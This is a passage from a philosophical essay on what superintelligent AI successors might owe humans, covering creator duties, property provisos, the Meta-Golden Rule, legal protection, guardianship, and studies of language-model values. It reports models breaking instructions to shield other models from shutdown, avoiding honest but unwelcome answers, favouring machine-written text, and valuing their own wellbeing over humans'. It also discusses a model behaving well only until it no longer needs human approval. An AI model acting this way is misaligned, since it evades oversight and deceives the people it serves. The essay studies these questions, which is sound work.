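Humans could rely on the same reasoning. A successor that gave human pain even a thousandth of the weight it gave its own could not justify torturing people for amusement. Many farm animals lack this protection today.

A duty to prevent suffering would still allow successors to leave humans without land, money or freedom, as would Hume's "gentle usage". Rawls likewise thought that people have duties of "compassion and humanity" towards animals but placed them outside his theory of justice. If preventing suffering were their only duty, successors could keep people permanently sedated. They could also make everyone infertile and keep them comfortable in old age, until there were no humans left to suffer.

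Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, discuss a steer that lives happily on green hills until a rancher slaughters it for meat. The rancher would never have bred it otherwise, but Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure whether this excuses the killing. They are sure that the parents in another case, Ana and Vijay, act wrongly. Ana and Vijay have a son who is happy for eight years. On his ninth birthday, they decide that they would rather spend the money on a boat, and since they can't easily find anyone else to look after him, they kill him painlessly. Concern about suffering therefore can't explain why this is so terrible. The boy has lost the rest of his life, which his parents had no right to take.

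Concern for suffering is the reason successors would find hardest to dispute, but it secures the least for humans. A successor could widen its concern to include the good things people would lose by dying. But if it simply added up benefits, humans would again be competing with super-beneficiaries, who might have more to lose.

### What creations owe their makers

Humans could claim to have made their successors or given birth to them, which cattle cannot claim about humans. The nearest familiar case is what grown children owe their parents. Aristotle treated this as a debt so large that a son could never repay it. Jane English argued in 1979 that grown children owe no such repayment. In her view, someone who asks for a favour incurs a debt, but children never asked for their parents' sacrifices. Whatever they should do for their parents comes from the friendship between them, and ends if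 the friendship does.

Other philosophers appeal to gratitude, which isn't quite the same as repayment. Someone who nursed a neighbour through an illness deserves warmth and consideration in return, and it would be odd to give her the same amount of nursing and consider the matter closed. Simon Keller's 2006 explanation is that parents and children can give each other goods they can't get from anyone else, such as a lasting part in the other's life.

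None of these theories gives humans much of a claim on machines. If a superintelligence owed the company that built it the $10 billion it cost, it might repay the debt within a month and owe nothing more. A theory based on friendship would protect only people who were friends with their successors. Keller's theory would apply only if humans received something irreplaceable from a relationship with the machine, and building it doesn't by itself create such a relationship.

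Gratitude looks more promising, but being created may not be enough to warrant it. People usually owe thanks to someone who meant to benefit them, and companies build AI largely to sell it. A digital mind also wouldn't have been worse off if the company had built something else, because it would never have existed. It could still be glad to be alive, and it might owe thanks to engineers who took trouble to give it a good character and spare it misery. But it would be thanking them for how they made it rather than for creating it at all. If they had made it carelessly or treated it cruelly, it might owe them nothing.

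Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a human-level mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run. After two years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription than keep the robot running, and tells it that it should be thankful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza reject this argument for the same reason they condemn Ana and Vijay. A child may in some sense owe its existence to its parents, but this is "not a callable debt".

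They think makers have stronger duties to their creations than their creations have to them. Makers choose to bring a dependent being into existence and decide much of what it will be like, including perhaps how happy it is by default, so they owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as a parent or even a god would. It doesn't follow that the creation owes its makers as much, because it didn't choose the relationship, design them, or cause them to need anything.

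A duty owed to makers might not protect every human. A few thousand engineers build the AI systems, and millions of people wrote the texts that the systems learn from, mostly without knowing it. A herder in Mongolia who has never written anything online may have played no part, so the duty wouldn't cover her. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, doubts that either an individual creator or humanity as a whole could claim privileges for having designed a superintelligence. He suggests that caring for one's parents grew out of human societies in which the old passed on knowledge. This may explain why a machine wouldn't feel a duty to its makers, but the machine could have that duty without feeling it.

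Posthumans who began as human children could have family obligations to humans. If a woman becomes an upload and is still the same person, her mother is still her mother. Growing much cleverer than one's parents has never cancelled what one owes them. But this would help only people with posthuman relatives.

### The claim of having been here first

Humans also occupied the Earth before any successor did. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people can come to own unowned land by working on it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick weakened this condition in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), allowing people to take something unowned if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed free for everyone to use. Under his version, the taker can make up for losses with other benefits, but may not, for example, claim the only waterhole in a desert and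 charge whatever he likes for a drink.

For Nozick, taking people's land without their consent violates their rights, however much more well-being the thief would get from it. His proviso concerns what nobody owns, which might include sunlight, the open sea and most of the solar system.

Suppose a thousand herders each earn 100 units of income a year by grazing animals on an unowned desert. Successors then fence off the desert and cover it with solar panels that yield 10,000 units a year per herder. How much the successors owe the herders depends on what we compare the herders' situation with.

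| If successors hadn't fenced off the desert | Yearly payment that leaves each herder no worse off |
|---|---|
| It stays open for everyone to use, as Nozick assumes | 100 |
| The herders claim it and put up poorer panels of their own | 600 |
| Herders and successors own it jointly, and split the gain over grazing equally | 5,050 |

Under Nozick's baseline, successors may keep 99% of the yield and leave the herders exactly as rich as they were. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick gives no good reason to ignore the other possibilities. The herders lost the chance to graze on the desert and also the chance to develop it themselves.

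The payment could fall to nothing, depending on the comparison we use. Suppose cheap medicines from the successors' factories are already worth 120 units a year to each herder. Compared with a world that had an open desert and no successors, each herder is 20 units better off without any payment. But if we compare the herders' lives with and without the fence, each has 120 units instead of 220, so the successors still owe each herder 100. The second comparison seems fairer when the factories could run without the desert. Under the first, any useful newcomer could take things without paying, up to the value of the benefits it had already brought.

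The proviso is strongest for resources that humans depend on. For example, successors who surrounded the sun with solar collectors and left the Earth dark would have to replace all the crops humans could no longer grow. The proviso gives humans no claim to resources in distant galaxies, because no human uses them.

Arguments based on who came first can also be turned against humans. If occupying land is enough to own it, wolves have a claim against farmers. If ownership requires using land productively, successors could say that humans were wasting theirs. European colonists used Locke's theory against Native Americans in much this way. Nozick's proviso partly avoids the problem because it protects people from losses whether or not they used the land well.

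### Boundaries between unlike minds

In a series of essays on otherness and control, Carlsmith asks how agents with very different values should live together. One essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, is named after an imaginary AI that wants only to turn the universe into paperclips. The essay describes an interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens. Fridman and the aliens want very different things for the aliens' society. Fridman eventually agreed that he wouldn't simply slaughter them all to escape, even though he could.

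In that story a human is the fast mind, and the aliens are in the position humans would have among successors. Carlsmith thinks Fridman's answer shows a kind of niceness that gives other agents' preferences some weight of their own. The aliens' desire not to die is itself a reason not to kill them. Niceness also includes helping others on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice.

Carlsmith's essay also discusses boundaries, using the example of a law-abiding sect whose members spend their money on making paperclips and stack them neatly in their backyards. Their neighbours may find this pointless, but in a liberal society it is none of their business, just as it is none of their business if Jim watches bad television. Carlsmith notes that a strict utilitarian would be less tolerant, since Jim would get more pleasure from Mozart. If the liberal view is right, a successor may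 not take over Jim's house merely because it could put the house to better use, and Jim doesn't have to show that his evenings produce as much well-being as the successor's would.

Carlsmith then supposes that the sect becomes the most powerful group on Earth by honest means. It leaves everyone else a secure and very large backyard but turns most of the universe into paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property, because distant galaxies don't belong to humans in any meaningful sense. By the same reasoning, successors could leave humans a tiny fraction of the universe without taking anything that belonged to them.

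This approach relies on knowing where the boundaries are. Carlsmith admits that it is often unclear when something comes to belong to someone, whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and how far the rich may be taxed to help the poor. He also describes respect for boundaries as an ethic that humans have, and doesn't claim that most other kinds of agent would arrive at it.

Boundaries have exceptions too. Parents may not torture a child in their own home, and other people may break in to stop them. Yudkowsky gave his imagined aliens an equivalent of factory farming to tempt Fridman to intervene, and humans actually practise factory farming. Carlsmith accepts that preventing serious suffering can justify crossing a boundary, and expects similar problems over digital minds on personal computers. So successors who respected human self-government might still close factory farms, but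 they would need a further argument to take over the rest of human affairs.

### When leaving humans alone is not enough

Successors might respect every boundary and still leave people to starve. Suppose a family earns 100 units a year and spends 50 on food and power. Successors lawfully buy up farmland and electricity for their own purposes, and prices rise fourfold, so the family's essentials now cost 200 units. Nobody has entered their home or taken anything from them, but they can't survive. A duty not to harm that covers only violence and theft wouldn't protect them.

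Scanlon's theory can do more to support a duty to humans. He accepted a principle of rescue, on which anyone who can prevent something very bad with only a slight sacrifice should do so. For beings who controlled most of the world's production, feeding a few billion people could be a very slight sacrifice, and it might stay slight every year. Carlsmith's idea of help that takes little from the helper supports the same conclusion. But both arguments depend on the sacrifice staying small, and on successors comparing it with their whole wealth rather than with what else they could do with the food and power.

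The family would have a stronger claim if the successors were responsible for its situation. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that a maker's duties grow with its control over what the creation is like and the environment it lives in. Successors wouldn't have made humans, but they might come to control nearly everything that humans need. Someone who dams a river and leaves the village downstream dry must bring the villagers water, even if she would have owed them nothing if the river had dried up naturally. In the same way, successors who made it impossible for people to feed themselves would owe them food as a remedy, even if providing it came to take a lot of resources.

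## Would successors act on such duties?

Successors could work out exactly what they owe to people whose livelihoods they have ruined and still not provide it. Similarly, a landlord may accept that a deposit belongs to his tenant but keep it because the tenant is moving abroad and won't sue. He has a duty to return the money but no motive strong enough to make him do it.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) separates moral reasons for following a norm from prudential ones, which concern the agent's own interests. He expects superintelligences to follow a norm when doing so is in their interest. If the only reasons are moral, whether they follow it may depend on whether they care about morality for its own sake. Humans could therefore hope that successors will benefit from treating humans well, or that they will care about morality.

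### The Meta-Golden Rule

I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" appeals to successors' interests. Vinge paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had published it, and in his notes he asks readers for help finding it. The closest he found were writings on "metalaw", a set of rules for dealing with extraterrestrials. Anyone assessing the rule therefore has to reconstruct the argument for it.

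Suppose a successor is far stronger than humans but can't be sure that nothing is stronger than it. It has to adopt some policy towards weaker beings, and a stronger being might one day treat it according to that policy. Let *c* be what kindness costs the successor, and *B* the difference to it between good and bad treatment by the stronger being. Let *p* be the chance that its treatment depends on its policy, so that it gets the good treatment if it has been kind and the bad treatment if it hasn't. Kindness always costs *c* and gains *B* with probability *p*, so it pays when

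*p* × *B* > *c*.

Suppose the successor owns a million units of resources and a hostile superior would take them all, so *B* is a million. The shares in the table range from 0.01% in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise to 10% in their most ambitious proposal.

| Share left to humans | Cost to the successor, in units | Kindness pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
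| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A cautious successor might well leave humans the smallest share on these grounds. It would need to be much more worried to leave them a tenth of everything.

The table assumes that a stronger being would let a kind successor keep all it has. Another fairly natural guess is that the stronger being would copy the successor's policy exactly, leaving the successor the same percentage of wealth that the successor left humans. If the stronger being is a thousand times as rich, 0.01% of its wealth is 100,000 units, and the successor gains on average from leaving humans 0.01% when *p* is above 1 in 1,000. Raising the share to 10% multiplies both the cost and the benefit by a thousand, so the threshold doesn't move. A successor that valued every unit equally would then do best to give humans nothing if *p* were just below 1 in 1,000, and everything if it were just above.

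Some superiors might also punish kindness. Aliens could regard humans as an infestation and think badly of whoever let them spread. If the chance of a reward for kindness is 3 in 10,000 and the chance of an equally large punishment is 2.5 in 10,000, the difference is only 1 in 20,000, which is too small to justify even the 0.01% share.

### Who would do the rewarding?

Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and reported that most of his friends didn't believe it because its payoff in game theory is so hard to spell out. In ordinary reciprocity, the person who receives a favour returns it. Humans couldn't return a successor's favour, so a third party would have to, and it would need its own reason, presumably that it also feared something stronger. In Scott Alexander's story of the hundred numbered men, the agreement unravelled because Mr. 100 knew that nobody could hurt him. If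 none of the men could see his own number, none would know he was safe, and the unravelling couldn't start.

Bostrom warns, however, that some prudential reasons for good behaviour depend on kinds of uncertainty that may not last. For example, a superintelligent successor that had searched a thousand galaxies and found only bacteria would have less prudential reason to be kind than it had before the search.

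Chakrabarti (2025) asks future AI systems to spare humanity in an open letter, which revises a 2023 letter by James Miller and others. The letter lists several possible superiors that an AI might have. The AI might be inside a computer simulation that its designers are running to test whether it can be trusted. It might meet aliens who have been picking up Earth's broadcasts for decades, or a rival AI that is hiding from it. It might also create its own superiors. Because nothing travels faster than light, it could not closely control agents it sent to distant stars, and their goals might drift from its own. By sparing its makers, it would help establish a norm that creations spare their creators.

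The suggestion about later creations is probably the best of these, because the AI would know that such beings existed, and those beings would know how it had treated humans. But the AI could also protect itself by never building anything that could overpower it. A distant agent strong enough to destroy its maker would follow the norm only if it cared about the norm or feared its own creations.

Chakrabarti also makes an argument that does not depend on a superior. Destroying humanity is very hard to undo, and an AI that expects to learn much more may later discover a reason to want humans around, so keeping them alive preserves that option. However, this could justify keeping only a small human population, perhaps a frozen one.

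Van Belle coined the word "recurprocity", from "recursive" and "reciprocity", for his version of the rule. An artificial superintelligence that treats humans well may hope for similar treatment from the superintelligence that succeeds it, and so on down the generations. This is one of eight moral principles he thinks such beings might hold. He rates his confidence in it as high, but he describes his ratings as subjective and acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports the list. An advantage of his version is that it relies on a fairly likely event. AI companies already replace their models every few months, and a machine could more reasonably expect to become obsolete than to meet aliens. It would still need some reason to think that its replacement would care how it had behaved.

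Humans are the only available test of the rule, because they have power over weaker animals and many of them now expect machines far cleverer than themselves within a few decades. Vinge thought that if people could follow the rule, it might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. People farm and kill tens of billions of land animals a year, and hardly anyone has stopped eating meat out of concern for how a superintelligence might treat humans.

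### The cosmic host

Bostrom gives a more general reason to think that something stronger exists. He defines the "cosmic host" as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. These might be civilisations that span galaxies, the people running a simulation, other superintelligences or God. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. For example, if the universe is infinite, it almost certainly contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, even if none is close enough for humans ever to see.

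The host might have norms, much as countries have the Geneva Conventions. Bostrom thinks newcomers would have moral as well as prudential reasons to respect these norms. He compares this to sharing a train sleeping compartment with people who all want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. He concludes that humans should try to build superintelligence that will be a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in its demands.

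Most of the host may be too far away to reward or punish anyone directly. Bostrom suggests that distant beings could still coordinate by predicting each other. If a successor cares about what happens in a region the host controls, the host could base its actions there on how it predicts the successor will behave here. This requires each side to model the other well enough without having met it.

Even if this argument works, it gives a successor a reason to please the host, which may not care much about humans. Bostrom warns that insisting on human welfare alone could be objectionable. He imagines several ways to weight each party's influence over the norms, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and extra votes for civilisations that came first. Humans might do well under the first rule, but they would have almost no say under the second, and the third would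 count against them as newcomers. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced aliens and AIs would want, and about whether minds with different origins would come to think alike.

### Relying on successors' own laws

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about what future robots value and more about whether they obey the law. He compared humans among vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the country to respect their property. Robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law covered humans, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

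This proposal relies on successors' self-interest, so it could work even if they weren't kind and feared nothing above them. Suppose humans own 0.01% of everything, and seizing it would weaken the rules that protect the successors' 99.99%. If the seizure raised the chance of a general breakdown, in which successors lost everything, by more than about 1 in 10,000, they would on average lose more than they gained. The argument requires many successors of roughly similar strength, because a single dominant one could ignore the law. Chakrabarti, who urges AIs to respect property, makes the same exception for an AI that is certain of its future dominance.

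The obvious objection is that successors could uphold the law among themselves while excluding humans, as people have done to other people. Before the Civil War, courts in the American South enforced debts and contracts between slaveholders while treating enslaved people as property. Denying enslaved people the right to own anything gave planters no reason to fear for their own land, because everyone knew who belonged to which group.

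How safe humans would be therefore depends partly on where successors could draw such a line. A rule that obsolete beings can't own property would threaten every digital mind, since each would eventually be slower than the latest version. Older digital minds would have good reason to fight that rule, but little reason to fight one that applied only to biological beings. Humans would be harder to exclude if they owned companies jointly with digital minds, or if many digital minds were uploads with living human relatives, because a court that cancelled human property would then harm its own citizens. These ties would have to last as long as humans needed the protection, and they would probably weaken as humans owned a smaller share of the economy.

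### Does greater intelligence bring better morals?

If self-interest isn't enough, humans would have to rely on successors to be moral. Good was hopeful that machines could at least learn ethics. In *Ethical Machines* (1982), he imagined giving a machine discussions of ethics and many examples of conduct that people call ethical, then letting it formulate a consistent general theory.

Van Belle considers a stronger claim, that beings with a higher level of consciousness will have more compassion, fairness and concern for the weak. He has low confidence in this principle, because power often corrupts and because a machine could gain great power without becoming more conscious. He is more confident that successors would vary more in their morality than humans do, with the best of them better than people can imagine and the worst much more malicious. He is also confident that they would put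 their own needs above human ones. Together, these principles are less reassuring than recurprocity alone. If one successor in a hundred were malicious, human safety would depend on whether the other ninety-nine were willing to restrain it.

The main argument against expecting goodness from intelligence is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to get what one wants. Improving a chess program helps it win more games but doesn't give it a reason to let a lonely opponent win. Bostrom, who later called this argument the orthogonality thesis, held in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) that it would be up to the designers of a superintelligence to specify its original motivations, and that choosing human-friendly ones was crucial because the machine might become unstoppable.

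One reply is that intelligence also includes thinking about which goals are worth having. If there are moral truths, a far better thinker should be more likely to discover them. But it would also have to act on what it discovered. A con artist may understand loneliness better than most social workers and use that understanding to rob widows. Kant's followers would say that he has a reason to stop whether he wants to or not, and they may be right, but he can still fail to act on that reason. Agar's proposal that humans defer to the moral judgement of wiser beings has the same gap, because a being with good moral judgement can fail to act on it.

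The orthogonality thesis is also easy to overstate. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. AI companies don't pick goals at random, since they train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, and then train them further to be helpful and decent. Whether this training produces machines that value humans is partly an empirical question.

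### How present models rank people

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what is valued by today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option, then looked for a single scale of value that would explain the choices. Such a scale explained the choices of larger models better, and the largest models almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

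The researchers varied the number of lives being compared and calculated how many people of one nationality a model valued as much as a given number of another. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans.

These ratios may partly reflect how little weight the models give to the number of lives, rather than contempt for Americans. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves on which each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of value. Suppose a model's score for saving Japanese people is 0.33 points higher than its score for saving the same number of Americans. If each doubling adds a full point, saving about 1.26 times as many Americans makes up the difference. If each doubling adds only a tenth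 of a point, it takes about ten times as many. The model's preference between the countries is the same in both cases, and the larger ratio comes from giving less weight to the number of lives. That is still worrying, but it doesn't mean the model treats an American as worth a tenth of a Japanese person.

More encouragingly, larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion. They were also more opposed to future changes to their own values, which is reassuring only if those values are good.

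Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings affect what models do. They found consistent preferences in seven newer models, then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving a number of lives in one country. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of AI judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could have tried harder.

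The models did produce worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. So the stated consequences of a task can affect a model's work, but the models' rankings of nationalities and religions apparently didn't. This is good evidence against treating GPT-4o's exchange rates as predictions of how it would act.

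Models do act on other preferences. In Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, even when those answers would help. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, many of which the training objectives didn't explain. If that trend continues, successors could have strong motives that nobody planned. These motives would still be hard to measure. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) cites research by Gu and colleagues in which minor changes to a question's format reversed several commercial models' choices.

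### Do models favour their own kind?

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for discrimination against humans in ordinary business decisions. They collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions, then chose which product, paper or film to recommend. To keep the comparison fair, the models wrote the advertisements from a list of facts taken from the human versions. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice for texts written by two of the models, without knowing who had written what.

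| Texts written by GPT-4 | Models chose the AI-written version | Humans chose the AI-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The comparison with humans matters because the AI-written texts might simply have been better. But only 13 people took part, six for each kind of text, so the human figures are rough. Models and humans showed no real difference on film summaries by the older GPT-3.5.

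*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recomputed the results from 21,828 valid choices to test whether each model preferred its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the text's general appeal and the model's general habits would predict. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap of five points. The models shared a preference for machine-written prose but showed no clear preference for their own. This may be worse for humans than if each model favoured itself, because the models would then at least disagree about whom to favour.

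This bias is more against human prose than against humans, since a person can get around it by asking a chatbot to write the advertisement. Laurito and colleagues worry that the best models could one day be available only to AI agents and the companies that own them. Those agents might then gradually start to deal mostly with one another. In such an economy, Hanson's law could protect every human's property while fewer and fewer firms wanted to trade with humans.

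There is also some evidence about loyalty between machines. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that models sometimes break their instructions to protect another model from shutdown. Van Belle takes this as a sign of a "brotherhood" mentality, but a replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found that models were about as willing to break their instructions to protect a human colleague who might be fired.

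All of these experiments study systems that people train and can switch off. Under those conditions, a model that cared about humans and a model that was merely being careful would have reason to behave alike, and their behavior would differ only once the careful one no longer needed human approval. Researchers could learn more by putting models in charge of weaker systems and making kindness require a sacrifice, but a capable model might suspect it was being tested. Good results would also apply only to the model tested, and a successor might come from several further rounds of design, most of them carried out by other machines.

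## What would a decent life for humans under superior beings require?

Successors that wanted to do right by humans would still have to work out what humans needed from them. Food and shelter are the easy part, but people with plenty of both might find it hard to live beside beings, or even objects, that outdid them at everything.

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, noticed an early form of this in California in 1942, when he visited an exhibition of new machines with a friend he calls T. When the machines started up, T. lowered his eyes, fell silent and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed of how clumsy they were beside the machines. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human", 1956), Anders named this feeling "Promethean shame", after the Titan who gave people fire. He thought people felt it because they had been born rather than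 made. Unlike the machines, T.'s hands hadn't been designed for a task and couldn't be replaced with a better model.

T's embarrassment is weak evidence because he is only one man, and people don't always react as he did. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still enjoy playing. But chess is a limited comparison, because most people don't need to win at it to earn a living or have a say in politics.

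### Yesterday's child

T. could at least take comfort that every other human was in the same position. By contrast, in *Yesterday's Child* (2019), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines people going out of date one year group at a time, like cars. Significant genetic enhancement would probably require editing an embryo, so nobody could upgrade later. If the technology improved quickly, children conceived in 2035 would have better genes than those conceived in 2030, but worse genes than those conceived in 2040. In an earlier paper, *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), Sparrow called the resulting competition an "enhanced rat race".

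Sparrow expects employers to want each year group for only a few years. Parents who had paid for the best available genes would soon, by their own standards, have an inferior child. Everyone could look down on people older than themselves, but Sparrow cites evidence that being outranked distresses people more than outranking others pleases them. He worries most about how people would understand themselves. Only products become obsolete, so people who could be outdated by newer versions would have become a kind of product. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had warned that genetic enhancement would blur the line between the born and the made, and Sparrow thinks obsolescence strengthens that warning. People whose parents had refused enhancement would be outdated too.

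Sparrow doubts that genetic technology will improve so fast, but he assumes it will because enthusiasts for enhancement do. He admits that it is somewhat quixotic to object to a technology because it is likely to improve. *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* argues that the assumption is wrong. Thousands of genetic interactions influence a trait like intelligence, and researchers would have to wait decades to see whether an edit had worked. Edits also have side effects. An edit that a Chinese scientist made in 2018 to protect two babies from HIV may have made them more vulnerable to West Nile virus. With gains so slow and mixed, nobody could neatly rank the generations.

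That is a good reply about genes, but it doesn't apply to machines, which companies can test and replace within months. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, considers AI the nearer threat, because machines have already made human skills obsolete in some farm, factory and clerical work, while genetic enhancement is still speculative. He argues that obsolescence is a crisis only for people who value a life by what it produces, and that it could be a chance to live for friendship, fulfilment and play. Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, also thinks people can avoid the shame and regret. People with the gene for Huntington's disease may have only forty or fifty good years, but they aren't obsolete, and their lives can go well if they and others respond well. He says he would be furious if the government, over worries about obsolescence, had banned an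 enhancement that would have given him eighty extra years because later children might get 240.

Savulescu and Danaher are right that people don't become worthless when others outdo them. But a woman who has stopped judging herself by her salary still needs an income, and changing her attitude won't make an employer hire her. How well she lives will also depend on the arrangements her society makes.

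### Pensions, reserves and utopia

A decent arrangement would have to provide material security, so that people could afford food, power, housing and medicine. It would also have to allow self-government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a patient whose nurses bring her everything she needs but plan every hour of her day has very little control. Finally, people would need recourse, a way to keep their security and self-government if the stronger party changed its mind.

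Moravec's scheme, in which taxes on robot-run companies would pay everyone a pension from birth, does fairly well at first. People could spend the money as they liked and vote to protect it. Their security would depend on prices. If pensions rose by 3% a year while machines bid up the price of land and power by 10% a year, after 25 years a pension would buy about a fifth as much land and power. As long as their votes counted, people could demand that pensions keep up with those prices.

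*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people could lose influence over their governments. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If citizens depend on government payments instead, the government has power over them and they have less influence on what it does. Giving each person shares in the robot companies would reduce this danger, though shareholders would still need courts to enforce their claims. *From Slaves to Synths?*, by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), suggests that the question may one day be whether AIs will recognise us as persons, rather than whether the law should recognise them.

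A reserve, such as the Earth in Moravec's other proposal, would offer more self-government. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants reject contact, feed themselves and run their own affairs. The islanders could do little if India changed its policy. In an 1868 treaty, the United States promised the Sioux a reservation that included the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux compensation, which came to more than $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land.

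A reserve is therefore safest when it contains nothing the stronger party wants. This is mildly encouraging for humans, because the Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the sun's light. Successors who left that light to humans and collected the rest would give up far less than the 0.01% that humans get under the 99.99% compromise. They might still want the Earth for its metals, or because it was the nearest planet when they started building.

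Kulveit and colleagues draw a less bleak comparison with the Indigenous peoples of North America today. Digital media and modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Humans on a reserve might likewise flourish without influencing anything outside it. (Whether their cultures would last is another matter.)

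Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) mostly assumes these problems away. It describes a future in which technology is mature, AI is safe and politics has gone well, and considers what people would do all day. They would have no jobs, and even their leisure could seem pointless. People would have little reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a device could put the knowledge straight into their heads. Bostrom thinks they would still have a lot, including pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also invent purposes, as golfers do, or get them from their ties to others. For example, a man who promised his dying father that he would look after the family orchard himself couldn't keep that promise by having a robot do it.

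This is a better answer to T.'s shame than any pension, because the son is the right person for the job, however clumsy he is. But such purposes need other people, who may come to prefer endlessly patient AI companions. Bostrom also assumes that things have gone well, so he doesn't show what people could do if their AI stopped supporting the utopia.

### Could superior beings be our guardians?

A successor might limit human self-government for humans' own good. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler argued in a chapter of *Human Enhancement* (2009) that much cleverer people could be justified in doing this to others. His argument doesn't require the cleverer people to have a higher moral status, because guardians are supposed to act for the person in their care.

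Most societies take some decisions away from people with serious intellectual disabilities. If the only reason were that others would decide better, the same reasoning would let a genius take over an average person's bank account. The usual view is that competence has a threshold. Anyone who can manage their own everyday affairs has a full right to do so, even if someone more intelligent would manage them better.

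Wikler accepts a threshold but says its height depends on how a society arranges ordinary life. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Future Incompetence* on Overcoming Bias, Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem dull on certain farms but do once they move to the city, where the majority has arranged things to suit itself. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the average person scores 100 and ordinary life demands 70. People who score 150 have no claim to rule the rest. Then most people enhance themselves to 200 and adopt contracts, medicines and machines that take a score of 140 to use safely. Someone who still scores 100 has lost no ability but is now incompetent. Wikler asks whether the enhanced could then take away the rights of the rest, presumably with humanitarian intent, and answers, "In a word: yes." He suspects that people who object may do so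 only because this time they would be the ones losing their rights.

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* replies that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of the incompetent, but doesn't let enhanced people restrict those of the cognitively normal. This is less reassuring because liberals haven't always set the threshold for competence fairly. John Stuart Mill, a leading liberal, wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. He had worked for the East India Company while it governed much of India. A superintelligent successor with liberal values could make the same exception for humans.

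*Epistocratic Paternalism* likewise holds that knowing better isn't enough to justify taking charge of a person or a whole people, but that a large enough gap in competence might be. So humans probably can't rely on an absolute right to be left alone. They have a better argument in how guardianship should already work among humans. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and argues that limited guardianship can protect people while leaving them freer. Someone may need help with a mortgage but not with choosing friends. On this approach, successors might stop humans from signing contracts they couldn't understand, but would have no reason to choose their religion, work or government for them.

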